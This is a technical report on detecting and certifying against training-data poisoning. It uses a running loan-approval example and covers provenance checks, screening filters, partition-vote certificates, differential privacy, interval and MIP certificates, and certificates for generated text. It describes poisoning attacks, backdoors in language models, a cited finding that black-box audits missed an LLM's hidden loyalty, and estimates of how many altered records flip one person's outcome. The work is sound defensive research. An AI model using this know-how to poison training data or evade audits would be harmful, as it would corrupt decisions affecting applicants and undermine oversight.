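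The lender should also keep everything it needs to retrain the model: the snapshot, the training program, all software versions, the settings and the seed, a number that determines every random choice in training. If a second run on the same data produces the same model, nobody swapped records during the first run or edited the weights afterwards. The comparison can't reveal poison that was already in the snapshot, because both runs would learn from it.

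If someone altered the 50 records after the loan officers entered them, comparing the snapshot with older backups will show which fields changed and when. If the figures were false from the start, all the copies will agree. The lender also needs to be able to repeat the training procedure to test whether the unaltered records would have led to an approval for Marta.

### Proof of training data

An outside firm that trains the model also writes the log and could falsify it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes methods by which a trainer could convince a verifier that certain data produced certain weights. The trainer hands over the data, the training code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The obvious test is to repeat the whole training run, but for a very large model this costs too much to do often.

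One of the cheaper tests relies on the fact that a language model fits a piece of text unusually well just after training on it. Let $L(d,W)$ be the loss on record $d$ at a checkpoint with weights $W$, and let $V$ be a set of records kept out of training. The verifier computes

$$M(d,W) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{d' \in V} L(d',W) \;-\; L(d,W).$$

On average, $M$ jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on $d$ and then slowly declines. If the records the trainer declared for a stretch of training show no such jump, the model probably did not train on them. The verifier can then rerun only that stretch.

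Choi and colleagues also prevent the trainer from choosing the starting weights or the order of the data. The trainer hashes the whole dataset and uses the result to set the random seed, so changing a single character of the data would lead to completely different starting weights and a different order. This makes it very hard to invent another dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints. It should also make it hard for a dishonest firm to hide a pattern in the random numbers, which the white-box backdoors in the previous section require.

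If the verifier samples 1% of the data, the new tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original training. In experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, the tests identified stretches of training where the researchers had secretly left out as little as 5% of the data.

The 50 altered records are 0.1% of the lender's data. A 1% sample would contain half an altered record on average, and one record without a jump is not suspicious. Deriving the seed from the data doesn't help either, because a dishonest firm could compute the order from the declared records and then swap 50 of them during training. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that any efficient test is almost certain to miss a difference of a few records. Their tests also do not detect small secret additions to the data, including those that insert backdoors, or small edits to the weights.

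These methods are still proposals. They have not been proven secure, they require the trainer to reveal confidential data and code, and they do not work when the training data are unknown in advance, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists verifying training data as an unsolved problem, along with proving that a model did not train on a particular record.

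Marta's lender can avoid most of this difficulty because its model is small. Training a weighted sum on 50,000 records takes an ordinary computer very little time, so an auditor can repeat the whole training run. If the two sets of weights differ slightly because the hardware differs, the auditor can compare the two models' decisions on all one million applicants, including Marta.

### Screening the records

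Provenance can't reveal a false figure that an authorised person entered before the first copy was made. To find one, the lender has to check the records themselves. Results from language models suggest that this is worth the effort. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that audits limited to a model's inputs and outputs mostly missed a narrow hidden loyalty, while monitoring of the training data detected poisoned examples. They warn that more sophisticated attacks might evade such monitoring.

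Many screening methods use the nearest neighbours of each record. In a feature-collision attack, for example, the poison might be a picture labelled "fish" whose internal representation lies among those of dogs. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that removes a record if its label is not the most common one among the $k$ records with the closest representations. The filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and 0.6% of the clean pictures, and a small network trained on the remaining data was 74.6% accurate. Against convex-polytope attacks on larger networks, it removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean pictures, and accuracy was 93.9%. No attack succeeded after filtering.

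*SAGE* reports that the same filter did worse in later tests, catching an average of between 19 and 219 of 500 poisons, depending on the attack. These tests strictly limited how much each picture could be changed, which probably keeps a poison's representation closer to those of its own class. Even so, the attacks succeeded in at most 20% of trials after filtering, so the filter may have caught the poisons that mattered most. De Gaspari and colleagues built a filter that compares each picture with the average of every class at several layers of the network, and similarly found that the poisons it missed had failed to influence the model.

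False labels can make a neighbour filter flag honest records. To see this, we can apply the filter with $k=3$ to the incomes and debts of the six borrowers from the earlier example, after the attacker has changed the labels of A and B to "defaulted".

| Past borrower | Label in the poisoned data | Three nearest other borrowers | Most common label among them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Defaulted (false) | B, C, E | Defaulted | Kept |
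| B | Defaulted (false) | A, D, C | Repaid | Removed |
| C | Repaid | A, B, D | Defaulted | Removed |
| D | Repaid | B, A, C | Defaulted | Removed |
| E | Defaulted | F, A, C | Defaulted | Kept |
| F | Defaulted | E, A, C | Defaulted | Kept |

The filter removes one false record and both remaining borrowers labelled "repaid". Everyone left is labelled "defaulted", so the lender would refuse Marta and every other applicant. Peri and colleagues recommend choosing $k$ larger than twice the number of poisons, so that genuine records outnumber them among the $k$ neighbours, but a set of six borrowers is too small for that.

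With 50,000 records there would be enough genuine neighbours, but borrowers who default often look much like borrowers who repay, so they don't form separate clusters as pictures of dogs and fish do. In the group of 60 borrowers from the beginning, 12 really had defaulted and the attacker added seven false defaults. A filter that compared each record with the rest of the group would remove all 19 defaults. Marta would get her loan, but the lender would lose the evidence that a fifth of such borrowers default.

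The advice on choosing $k$ does not suit the lender's data either. Peri and colleagues worked with ten classes and found that $k$ should be one to two times the size of the largest class. If 45,000 of the lender's borrowers repaid and 5,000 defaulted, most of the $k$ nearest neighbours of every record would be labelled "repaid", and the filter would discard all the defaulters. For uneven classes, Peri and colleagues suggest duplicating records from the smaller class until the two classes are the same size, but each neighbourhood would then include at least half of all the data.

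Activation clustering uses the same internal representations without a vote. It divides the records of each class into two clusters by the numbers in the network's last layer and treats the smaller cluster as poison. This can work if a backdoor trigger gives all the poisons something in common. In *SAGE*'s tests on four backdoors, clustering cut the success rate of one from 91% to 4% but left the other three at 89% to 94%. At the lender, clustering would probably divide the several thousand defaulters by something ordinary, such as whether they lost their jobs or borrowed too much, and the 50 altered records could fall in either cluster.

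### Comparing records with a few verified examples

*SAGE* proposes a method that starts from a small number of records an expert has confirmed as either clean or poisoned. Most earlier methods of this kind use only examples verified as clean, often hundreds or thousands of them, and can fail if even one of them is poisoned. One earlier detector performed worse than random selection when a single poisoned picture was among its 100 supposedly clean ones.

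1. Train a neural network on a separate collection of pictures, so that it gives similar representations to pictures with the same label. This network never learns from the suspect data.
2. Have an expert verify 22 of the suspect pictures: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two poisons.
3. Compute the representation of every suspect picture and its cosine similarity to each of the 22. Similarity is 1 when two representations point in the same direction.
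4. Give each picture a poison score, which is a weighted share of poisons among the 22. The more similar a verified picture is, the more weight it has.
5. Remove every picture with a score of at least 0.5 and train the final model on the rest.

Let $G$ be the verified set, and let $g_j$ be 1 if example $j$ is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The score of picture $i$, whose representation is $z_i$, is

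$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau\, \mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)}\, g_j}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau\, \mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)}},$$

where $\tau$ is a number, learned in step 1, that controls how quickly the weight falls as similarity decreases. Suppose $\tau$ is 10 and a picture has a similarity of 0.6 to all 20 clean examples. If its similarity to both poisons is 0.9, its score is 0.67 and the filter removes it. If its similarity to them is 0.8, its score is 0.42 and it stays.

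The next table compares this method with three other defences against the gradient matching attack, when 500 of the 50,000 pictures are poisoned. EPIC discards pictures whose gradients are isolated from the rest during training, and Meta-Sift ranks pictures by how likely they are to be clean. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 95% of trials and the model was 94.9% accurate.

| Method | Poisons caught, of 500 | Clean pictures lost | Test accuracy | Attacks that still succeeded |
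|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAGE* | 480 | 417 (0.8%) | 89.9% | 5% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 186 (0.4%) | 90.1% | 10% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 949 (1.9%) | 89.5% | 40% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,115 (41%) | 87.9% | 5% |

Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so a difference of five percentage points is a single trial. Accuracy fell by almost five points even with Deep k-NN, which removed only 225 pictures. Removing so few pictures can hardly explain that drop, so another difference in training may be responsible.

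Across three clean-label attacks and three limits on how much the attacker could change the pictures, *SAGE* caught at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average, removed 1.5% to 2% of the data, and lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 5.1 points. On TinyImageNet, it caught only 126 of 250 poisons, but the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%. The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. When the researchers chose them at random instead of taking two from each class, the filter removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures instead of about 200.

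The method needs two confirmed poisons, which the lender would have trouble getting, and anyone who has them already knows about the attack. It is therefore more useful for finding the rest of the poison after a payslip check has turned up the first cases. It has also been tested only on pictures, and nobody has tried it against an attacker who makes the poisons unlike one another to avoid it. More generally, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that coordinated poison can pass many common anomaly filters, though their attacks targeted the overall accuracy of linear models.

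Suppose a similar filter worked as well on loan records as *SAGE* did in the table. It would flag about 48 of the 50 altered records and 420 genuine ones. Only about one in ten flagged records would be poison, compared with about half in the experiment, because poison made up 1% of the pictures but makes up only 0.1% of the lender's records. Deleting all the flagged records would remove many honest borrowers whose files resemble the poison. The lender would do better to check all 468 against payslips and bank statements. This would take far less work than checking 2,900 records at random, and it would find nearly all of the altered records instead of about three. The lender could then correct the false figures and keep the genuine records.

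The two altered records that the filter missed would still be in the training data. They might be too few to change Marta's outcome, but the filter's catch rate is not enough to tell, because the effect depends on how much those two records influence the model compared with all the other records that resemble hers.

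## Training methods that guarantee an individual prediction

The lender can train its model so that a small number of altered records provably cannot change a particular prediction, even if the lender never finds them. Most of these methods produce a pointwise certificate.

### A vote among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit each record's effect by training only one of many models on it. The method would work as follows at the lender.

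1. Choose a number of parts, here 50, and a fixed rule that assigns each record to a part using only the record's own contents. For pictures, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder. The lender could do the same with a hash of each loan record.
2. Train one model on each part, which holds about 1,000 records. Sort the records and fix the random seed first, so that the same records always produce the same model.
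3. Run all 50 models on Marta's file and count the approvals and refusals. The majority decides, and a fixed rule settles ties.

Under the rule in step 1, an attacker who inserts or deletes a record changes only one part, because every other record stays where it was. Assigning records to parts in turn would not work, since deleting the first record would move all the others to different parts.

One insertion or deletion can therefore change at most one vote. At worst, a vote moves from the winning answer to the other one, which narrows the gap by two. If the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the other has $n_2$, the number of insertions and deletions that cannot change the outcome is at least

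$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 0 if a tie goes to the winning answer and 1 if it goes to the other. The brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 34 models approve Marta and 16 refuse her. If a tie means approval, $\rho$ is 9. Nine changes would at worst produce a vote of 25 to 25, and she would still get the loan. A tenth could make it 24 to 26. If a tie meant refusal, her certificate would cover only eight changes.

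Altering a record counts as two changes because it is equivalent to deleting the old version and inserting a new one. The new contents may put the record in a different part, so two votes can change. A certificate for nine changes therefore covers only four altered records. Marta's attacker altered 50 records, which counts as up to 100 changes. Even if all 50 models agree, they can certify at most 25.

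The lender could do better by assigning loans to parts by loan number alone, provided that the attacker can't change loan numbers. An altered record would then stay in its part and change at most one vote, so a vote of 34 to 16 would guarantee the prediction against up to nine altered records. But 50 altered records could still reach all 50 parts. To guarantee the prediction against that many, the lender would need a unanimous vote of 100 models, or a vote of at least 550 to 450 among 1,000 models, each of which would learn from only 50 loans.

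The rule could also use the name of the broker who arranged the loan. All of a broker's loans would then fall into one part, so a dishonest broker could change only one vote, however many of those loans they falsified. The parts would be uneven, though, and each model would be trained on loans from only a few brokers.

A certificate is useful even if the attack has already happened. The proof applies to any two training sets that differ by at most $\rho$ insertions and deletions, whichever is the clean one. Suppose the lender trains the 50 models on the data it has, 34 of them refuse Marta, and a tie means approval. If the attacker made no more than eight insertions and deletions, the lender would also have refused her using the unaltered records. This attacker therefore did not cause the refusal, though it may still be a mistake. The certificate also covers backdoors planted through those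 changes if the trigger, such as her name, is already in her file.

### What the vote costs

Each model learns from a small share of the data, so it is less accurate than a model trained on all of it. The vote makes up for some of this loss. The next table gives Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits, the small pictures of CIFAR-10, and German traffic signs. The last column gives the largest number of insertions and deletions at which at least half of the test pictures were both correctly classified and certified.

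| Data | Parts | Pictures per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered for half the test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
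| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

More parts mean more votes for the attacker to change, but also weaker models that agree less often. The extra votes outweighed this drawback for digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the typical certificate. Even with 50 parts, accuracy was 70%, far below the 94.9% that an undefended network reached in the tests of *SAGE*, although the two sets of experiments were not designed for comparison.

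These results are only a rough guide to loans. A weighted sum of 30 features needs much less training data than an image network, so 1,000 loans per model might be enough. With 50 loans per model, and a tenth of borrowers defaulting, each model would have only about five defaults to learn from.

People with unusual files are likely to get weak certificates. Suppose only 60 of the 50,000 past borrowers resemble an applicant. If the lender splits the data into 50 parts, about 15 of the models will have none of those 60 in their training data, and with 1,000 parts, about 940 will have none. Those models' predictions for the applicant will be based on less similar borrowers, and their votes may be divided. The lender can find out who is affected, because it can count the votes for every applicant without knowing who will repay. It could then have a loan officer decide the close cases.

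The loss of accuracy is much smaller if the attacker can change only labels. The inputs are then trustworthy, so every model can learn from all of them while seeing only the labels in its own part. With this variant and 250 parts, Levine and Feizi reached 90.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified at least half of the test pictures against 124 false labels, more than twice the 50 records Marta's attacker controls. The variant would protect the lender from a debt collector who reports false defaults but not from a broker who enters false incomes. A network can learn a lot of structure from pictures without labels, but probably less from a table of incomes and debts.

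### Sharing records and holding a run-off

The certificate above assumes that every change takes a vote from the winner. But some changed records may be in the training sets of models that voted against the winner anyway. Wang and colleagues use this in Finite Aggregation, the method behind their comparison of certified accuracy and certified fraction.

They divide the data into many small parts and give each part to several models. The lender might make 800 small parts of about 62 records and give each one to 16 of 800 models. Every model would then learn from 16 small parts, or about 1,000 records, as before. Suppose 544 of the models approve Marta, the same 68% as in the vote of 34 to 16. The gap is 544 − 256 = 288 votes. For each small part, count how many of its 16 models approve her, and list these counts from largest to smallest as $a_1, a_2, \dots$ If a tie means approval, her certificate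 is the largest $\rho$ for which

$$2\,(a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_\rho) \le 288 .$$

If some small parts each reached 16 approving models, 9 changes to those parts could close the gap, as before. But the average small part reaches only about 11, and at that rate 13 changes would not be enough. Marta's certificate therefore covers between 9 and 13 changes, depending on how the approving models are distributed.

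In practice the gain is small. On CIFAR-10, with each picture used by 32 models, the new calculation enlarged the certificates of 38% of test pictures by an average of 1.18 changes. The vote's accuracy stayed about the same, but the method required training 32 times as many models.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes, so that models that voted for other classes also help decide the result. Suppose 20 of 50 models classify a picture as a cat, 14 as a dog, and the other 16 as various other things. The cat leads by six votes. In the second round, all 50 models choose between cat and dog by comparing the scores they give to each. If 12 of the 16 prefer the cat, it wins by 32 to 18, a lead of 14. An attacker can still try to keep the cat out of the second round or get another class into it, so the certificate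 has to consider every way of changing the result and use the one that needs the fewest changes to the training data.

The next table shows certified fractions on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, for different numbers of insertions and deletions.

| Method | Networks trained | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 50 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |
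| The same with a run-off | 50 | 59.80% | 49.09% | 36.04% | 21.30% |
| Finite Aggregation | 800 | 60.55% | 48.85% | 34.61% | 19.90% |
| Finite Aggregation with a run-off | 800 | 61.71% | 51.18% | 37.12% | 22.08% |
| 16 networks averaged in each part, with a run-off | 800 | 61.87% | 52.71% | 41.51% | 27.47% |

The run-off needs no extra training, and at ten or more changes it did slightly better than Finite Aggregation, which used 16 times as many networks. The run-off also raised the certified fraction from 32.42% to 37.15% on digits with 1,200 parts and 500 changes, and from 74.15% to 74.88% on traffic signs with 50 parts and ten changes.

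Averaging 32 networks in each part, instead of 16, raised the CIFAR-10 figure at 20 changes from 27.47% to 47.61%. The gain is hard to explain, because the same doubling changed the traffic-sign figure by less than half a percentage point. Relying on such a large gain would be unwise until someone has reproduced it.

A run-off would not help Marta, because when the only possible answers are yes and no, the second round repeats the first. It could help if the lender had a third answer, such as referring the applicant to a loan officer. Even 20 changes amount to only ten altered records if each altered record can affect two parts, and ten records are 0.02% of a training set of 50,000.

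### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was developed to keep a model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its training data. It limits how much any single record can influence the model, which also limits what a poisoner can achieve.

The guarantee applies to training that involves chance. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard definition. Let $M(D)$ be the result of training on $D$, and let $D'$ differ from $D$ in one record. Training is differentially private with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

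$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

The parameter $\delta$ allows for a small probability of failure. If $\delta$ is zero and $S$ is the set of all models that refuse Marta, altering one record can multiply her chance of refusal by at most $\exp(\varepsilon)$. Each further record can multiply it by at most the same factor, so an attacker who alters $k$ records can multiply it by at most $\exp(k\varepsilon)$.

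| Altered records | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 148 | 1.65 | 1.05 |
| 50 | about $5 \times 10^{21}$ | 148 | 1.65 |

Suppose a model trained on the unaltered records would refuse Marta 5% of the time. With five altered records and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, her chance of refusal is at most 8.2%. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is 148 times 5%, which is more than 100% and so guarantees nothing. Her attacker altered 50 records, so the lender would need $\varepsilon = 0.01$ for the limit to be 8.2% again.

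If $\delta$ isn't zero, it grows too. For five records at $\varepsilon = 1$, the added probability is about $86\delta$.

The guarantee holds in both directions, so the lender can use it even if its data are already poisoned. The lender could train many models on the data it has and count how many approve Marta. If 10% do, and the attacker altered at most five records, then at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ at most 16.5% of models trained on the unaltered records would approve her.

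Unlike the certificates from voting, this limit is the same for every applicant, including those with unusual files. It is less useful to people near the borderline. If Marta's chance of refusal was originally 40%, the guarantee at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would still allow five altered records to raise it to up to 64%.

A common way to train privately is to cap the size of each record's gradient and add random noise at every step. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. Sosnin and colleagues also warn that private training can introduce discriminatory effects. Small groups are a particular concern, because limiting the influence of a few records also makes it harder to learn from the few genuine records of an unusual kind. The alternative is to train normally and add noise to each answer, but in practice this has given a worse balance between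 privacy and accuracy.

### Certificates for ordinary training

The lender may prefer to keep its usual single model and find out how much an attacker could have changed it. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called Abstract Gradient Training, which the 2025 paper extends. For every weight in the model, the method keeps an interval that contains all the values training could have produced under any allowed attack.

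At the start, each interval is a single number, because the attacker cannot change the starting weights. The training program then processes the records in batches. For each batch and each weight, the method calculates how large record $i$'s gradient could be if that record is clean, $u_i$, and how large it could be if the attacker altered it, $\tilde u_i$. Both take account of all the weights that earlier poisoning could have produced. If the batch has $b$ records and the attacker can alter $n$ of them, the average gradient for that weight is at most

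$$\frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{b} u_i \;+\; \text{the sum of the } n \text{ largest values of } \tilde u_i - u_i\right).$$

A corresponding calculation gives the smallest possible average. These two limits determine how much the interval can move and widen in that step. If the attacker can insert any record, training must also cap the size of each gradient, because a single extreme record could otherwise have an unlimited effect.

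After the last batch, the lender calculates the range of scores that Marta could get from weights in the final intervals. In the earlier example, she scores 6 for income and 4 for debts. If the model is a weighted sum without a constant, and the final intervals are 0.4 to 0.6 for the income weight and −0.5 to −0.3 for the debt weight, her score is at least 6 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.5 = 0.4. No attack within the budget can make it negative, so her approval is certified. If the intervals were 0.3 to 0.7 and −0.6 to −0.2, her lowest possible score would be −0.6, and her approval would not be certified.

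She might still be safe in the second case. The attack that lowers the income weight most may need different poisoned records from the attack that lowers the debts weight most, but the method assumes both happen at once. It also allows the attacker $n$ altered records in every batch, rather than in the whole training set. These overestimates of the attacker's power build up during training, so useful certificates often require large batches and short training. The certificates are weaker for deeper networks and for applicants near the decision boundary.

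The tested models were small or kept mostly fixed during retraining. One network, with a single layer of 50 units, predicted household electricity use. Another classified eye scans, using two convolutional layers (layers that look for local patterns) and a layer of 100 units. The researchers first trained it without one rare disease, then retrained only its last part on data that included the disease. When about 600 of the 6,000 scans in each batch could have false labels, the guaranteed accuracy fell to what the model had achieved before retraining. The largest model predicted a car's steering angles from camera images, and the researchers again retrained only the last layers.

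Abstract Gradient Training usually less than doubles training time. For handwritten digits, Sosnin and colleagues needed a few seconds, compared with about 20 hours to train the 3,000 models for Deep Partition Aggregation. But Deep Partition Aggregation gave stronger guarantees at every poisoning budget they tested. Abstract Gradient Training does better on yes-or-no questions than on problems with many classes, which is an advantage for a lender deciding whether to approve a loan.

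Slower calculations can make the intervals much narrower. On an artificial dataset of 128 records, with one false label and a model of ten weights, the fast method took 2.2 seconds and gave intervals with a total width of 339.7. The most precise method took 54 minutes and reduced the total width to 15.3.

### Exact answers for very small models

The precise method uses mixed-integer programming, a way to solve optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. For example, a variable can be 1 if the attacker alters a given record and 0 if not. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the attacker's choices, every step of training and the final predictions as one such problem. This is the two-level problem from the beginning of the report, with the lender's training written out in full.

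The solver improves two numbers as it runs. One is the harm done by the worst attack it has found, and the other is a proven limit on the harm any attack could do. When the two are equal, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate, though it may overstate the possible harm.

The tests used only single-layer linear models with 4 to 10 input features, trained on 80 to 320 records. With 100 records and one hour per problem, the solver could prove the exact worst case only for five or fewer false labels. Even five labels can be chosen from 100 in about 75 million ways. The researchers measured errors over a whole test set or the loss during training, but the same formulation can use one person's prediction as the attacker's goal.

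Marta's lender has 50,000 records, so it cannot use this method on its full model. But the exact results show how cautious the faster methods can be. Earlier interval methods could guarantee only 0% accuracy on all of these small problems, so a missing certificate is weak evidence of an attack.

### Certificates for generated text

Certifying the lender's recommendations is harder if a language model writes them, because the model produces text one token at a time, each token affects the ones that follow, and many different texts can mean the same thing. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes two guarantees: stability, which means that the attacker cannot change the text at all, and validity, which means that the attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful text.

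One method divides the fine-tuning data into parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote on every token. Suppose 20 models choose the first word of a recommendation, and 8 vote for "approve", 7 for "recommend" and 5 for "refuse". One changed vote could turn "approve" into "recommend", so the word is not stable. But "refuse" would need three changed votes to overtake both other words, if it loses ties. An attacker could therefore cause a harmless rewording more easily than a refusal.

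In the largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained models to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a model with one billion weights on each part. For the median test request, an attacker would need to make at least 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data, to make the models call a different valid tool. With 500 models, the highest possible guarantee is about 250 changes. The paper formally counts insertions and deletions as changes, so altering one example may count twice, as in the lender's vote.

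Almost all of the models chose the same tool for the median request, but they could agree on the wrong one. The vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model without fine-tuning. Producing one answer by vote took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model, although running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

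The guarantees were much weaker for longer text. In another experiment, the researchers trained three kinds of models, with 1 to 4 billion weights, on examples of better and worse answers, divided into 20 parts. With a run-off in each vote, the stretch of text that provably could not change was about eight tokens long for a budget of one change and about one token long for a budget of nine.

Validity was more robust. With a budget of nine, between 26% and 55% of prompts had a guarantee that the first token could not become the harmful one. The paper also reports figures above 90% for this budget, but those are for a certificate covering a batch of 100 prompts that the attacker has to poison at the same time. Someone who only wants to harm Marta needs to succeed on one prompt, so the lower figures apply.

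Voting also protected against a real attack that poisoned 10% of the examples, far more than any certificate covered. The attack succeeded in up to 48.9% of attempts against single models and in less than 6% against models that voted together.

A lender that wants a certificate for the decision about Marta should have the models vote on a single word, such as "approve" or "refuse", and write the explanation separately. The certificate would cover only the fine-tuning data. All the models start from the same downloaded model, so a backdoor in that model could change every vote at once.

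### Conditions for relying on a certificate

Every certificate is valid only if training followed the stated procedure. The proof for the vote fails if anything other than a model's assigned records can affect that model. For example, if the lender scales incomes by the average over all 50,000 records before dividing the records among the 50 models, one extreme income changes every model's input. Levine and Feizi found and corrected a small mistake of this kind in the code they built on.

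Screening can cause the same problem, because a few false labels can make a neighbour filter remove genuine records. If the lender filters all its data before dividing it, those removals can change the contents of many parts, so the lender should filter each part separately.

The certificates for ordinary training also apply only to one set of starting weights and one order of the records, so the lender must fix and record both. No certificate covers an attacker who can edit the finished weights or the program that counts the votes. An auditor can check for such edits by retraining the models from the signed snapshot and recounting the votes.

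The guarantee depends on how many records in the snapshot were false, which retraining cannot show. The lender has to estimate that number from its records of who could change which data, or by checking against payslips and bank statements. Finding nothing wrong in 2,900 random records would rule out 50 altered ones with 95% confidence, but under the original rule the guarantee from a vote of 34 to 16 covers only four. To be equally confident that there are no more than four, the lender would have to examine about 22,500 records and find every one genuine.

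## Measuring how easily one person's outcome could be changed

If Marta has no certificate, or only a weak one, the lender can still estimate how many altered records an attacker would need to change her outcome. This number differs greatly between targets. In 900 attacks on pictures of aeroplanes, each run eight times with different random starting weights, Xu and colleagues measured an average success rate of 78.94%. Of these attacks, 58.67% succeeded every time and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time, so the average is a poor guide to any one target.

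### Why some people are easier targets

A prediction is harder to change when many genuine records support it. Suppose the most efficient training method needs $n$ clean records to predict one person's outcome reliably. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that, with $N$ training records, no method can still predict that outcome reliably after more than about $N/n$ records are inserted or deleted. Beyond that point, a random sample of $n$ records would usually contain some poison.

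With the lender's 50,000 records, a person whose outcome takes 100 records to learn could withstand about 500 changes, while someone whose outcome takes 10,000 records could withstand about five. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the conjecture doesn't specify a constant factor.

Wang and colleagues prove the rule for several simplified problems. In one, the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so a model can only memorise them. An attacker then needs to alter only the records that match the target's input, however large the rest of the training set is. An applicant with a very unusual file is closer to this situation than one who resembles thousands of earlier applicants.

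People near the decision boundary are exposed for another reason. The genuine records already point in both directions, so a small push is enough.

### Four measures that need no attack

Xu and colleagues propose four measures that a defender can compute without attacking the model. Two of them come from watching ordinary training on clean data. The defender trains the model $M$ times from different random starting weights, for $N$ epochs each (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and records the model's answer for the target after every epoch. Let $h_{m,n}(x_t)$ be the answer in run $m$ after epoch $n$, and let $y$ be the true label. Ergodic prediction accuracy is the share of these answers that are correct:

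$$\text{EPA} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[h_{m,n}(x_t)=y].$$

On CIFAR-10, with 100 runs of 40 epochs, each picture received 4,000 answers, so an accuracy of 0.9 means that 3,600 were correct. The lender cannot compute this for Marta because nobody knows whether she would have repaid. The dominant prediction score avoids the problem by using the most common answer, whether or not it is correct:

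$$\text{DPS} = \max_{c}\ \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[h_{m,n}(x_t)=c].$$

If 3,000 answers approve Marta and 1,000 refuse her, her score is 0.75. A case that the model consistently gets wrong can also have a high score. The most common answer was correct for 80% of all 10,000 test pictures, but for 99.55% of the 2,000 pictures with the highest scores.

The third measure, poisoning distance, starts from the weights $\theta_c$ of a finished clean model. It uses $g_t$, the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label $y_t$, which also appears in gradient matching. If $h_\theta$ is the answer of a model with weights $\theta$, the distance is the smallest single step that produces the wrong answer:

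$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : h_{\theta_c - \eta g_t}(x_t) = y_t\}.$$

For a weighted sum with no constant, trained with the hinge loss, $g_t$ is Marta's file $x_t$ when the attacker wants a refusal. A step of size $\eta$ lowers her score $s$ by $\eta\|x_t\|^2$, so the distance $\delta$ is $s/\|x_t\|^2$. With weights of 0.5 for income and −0.4 for debts, Marta's income of 6 and debts of 4 give a score of 1.4 and a distance of 0.027. An applicant with an income of 5 and debts of 6 has a distance of 0.0016. Neither calculation includes how many past borrowers resemble the applicant.

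The fourth measure estimates how much poison it would take to reach the altered weights, $\theta_p = \theta_c - \delta g_t$. Training settles on these weights only if the gradients of all the records cancel out. The clean records pull the weights away from $\theta_p$, and the poison has to balance that pull. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated the most that one poisoned record can contribute. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the clean records at $\theta_p$ and there are $c$ classes, the lower bound on the budget is

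$$\tau = \max\left\{\frac{\langle \theta_p, \bar g\rangle}{W\big((c-1)/e\big)},\ 0\right\},$$

where $W(a)$ is the number $w$ for which $we^w=a$. Xu and colleagues print $c-1/e$ inside the brackets, but $(c-1)/e$ is the version that agrees with the two-class result of Lu and colleagues. With two classes and the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-ys})$, the denominator is about 0.278. If the numerator were 0.001, an attacker would have to add at least 0.36% as many records as the lender already has, or about 180.

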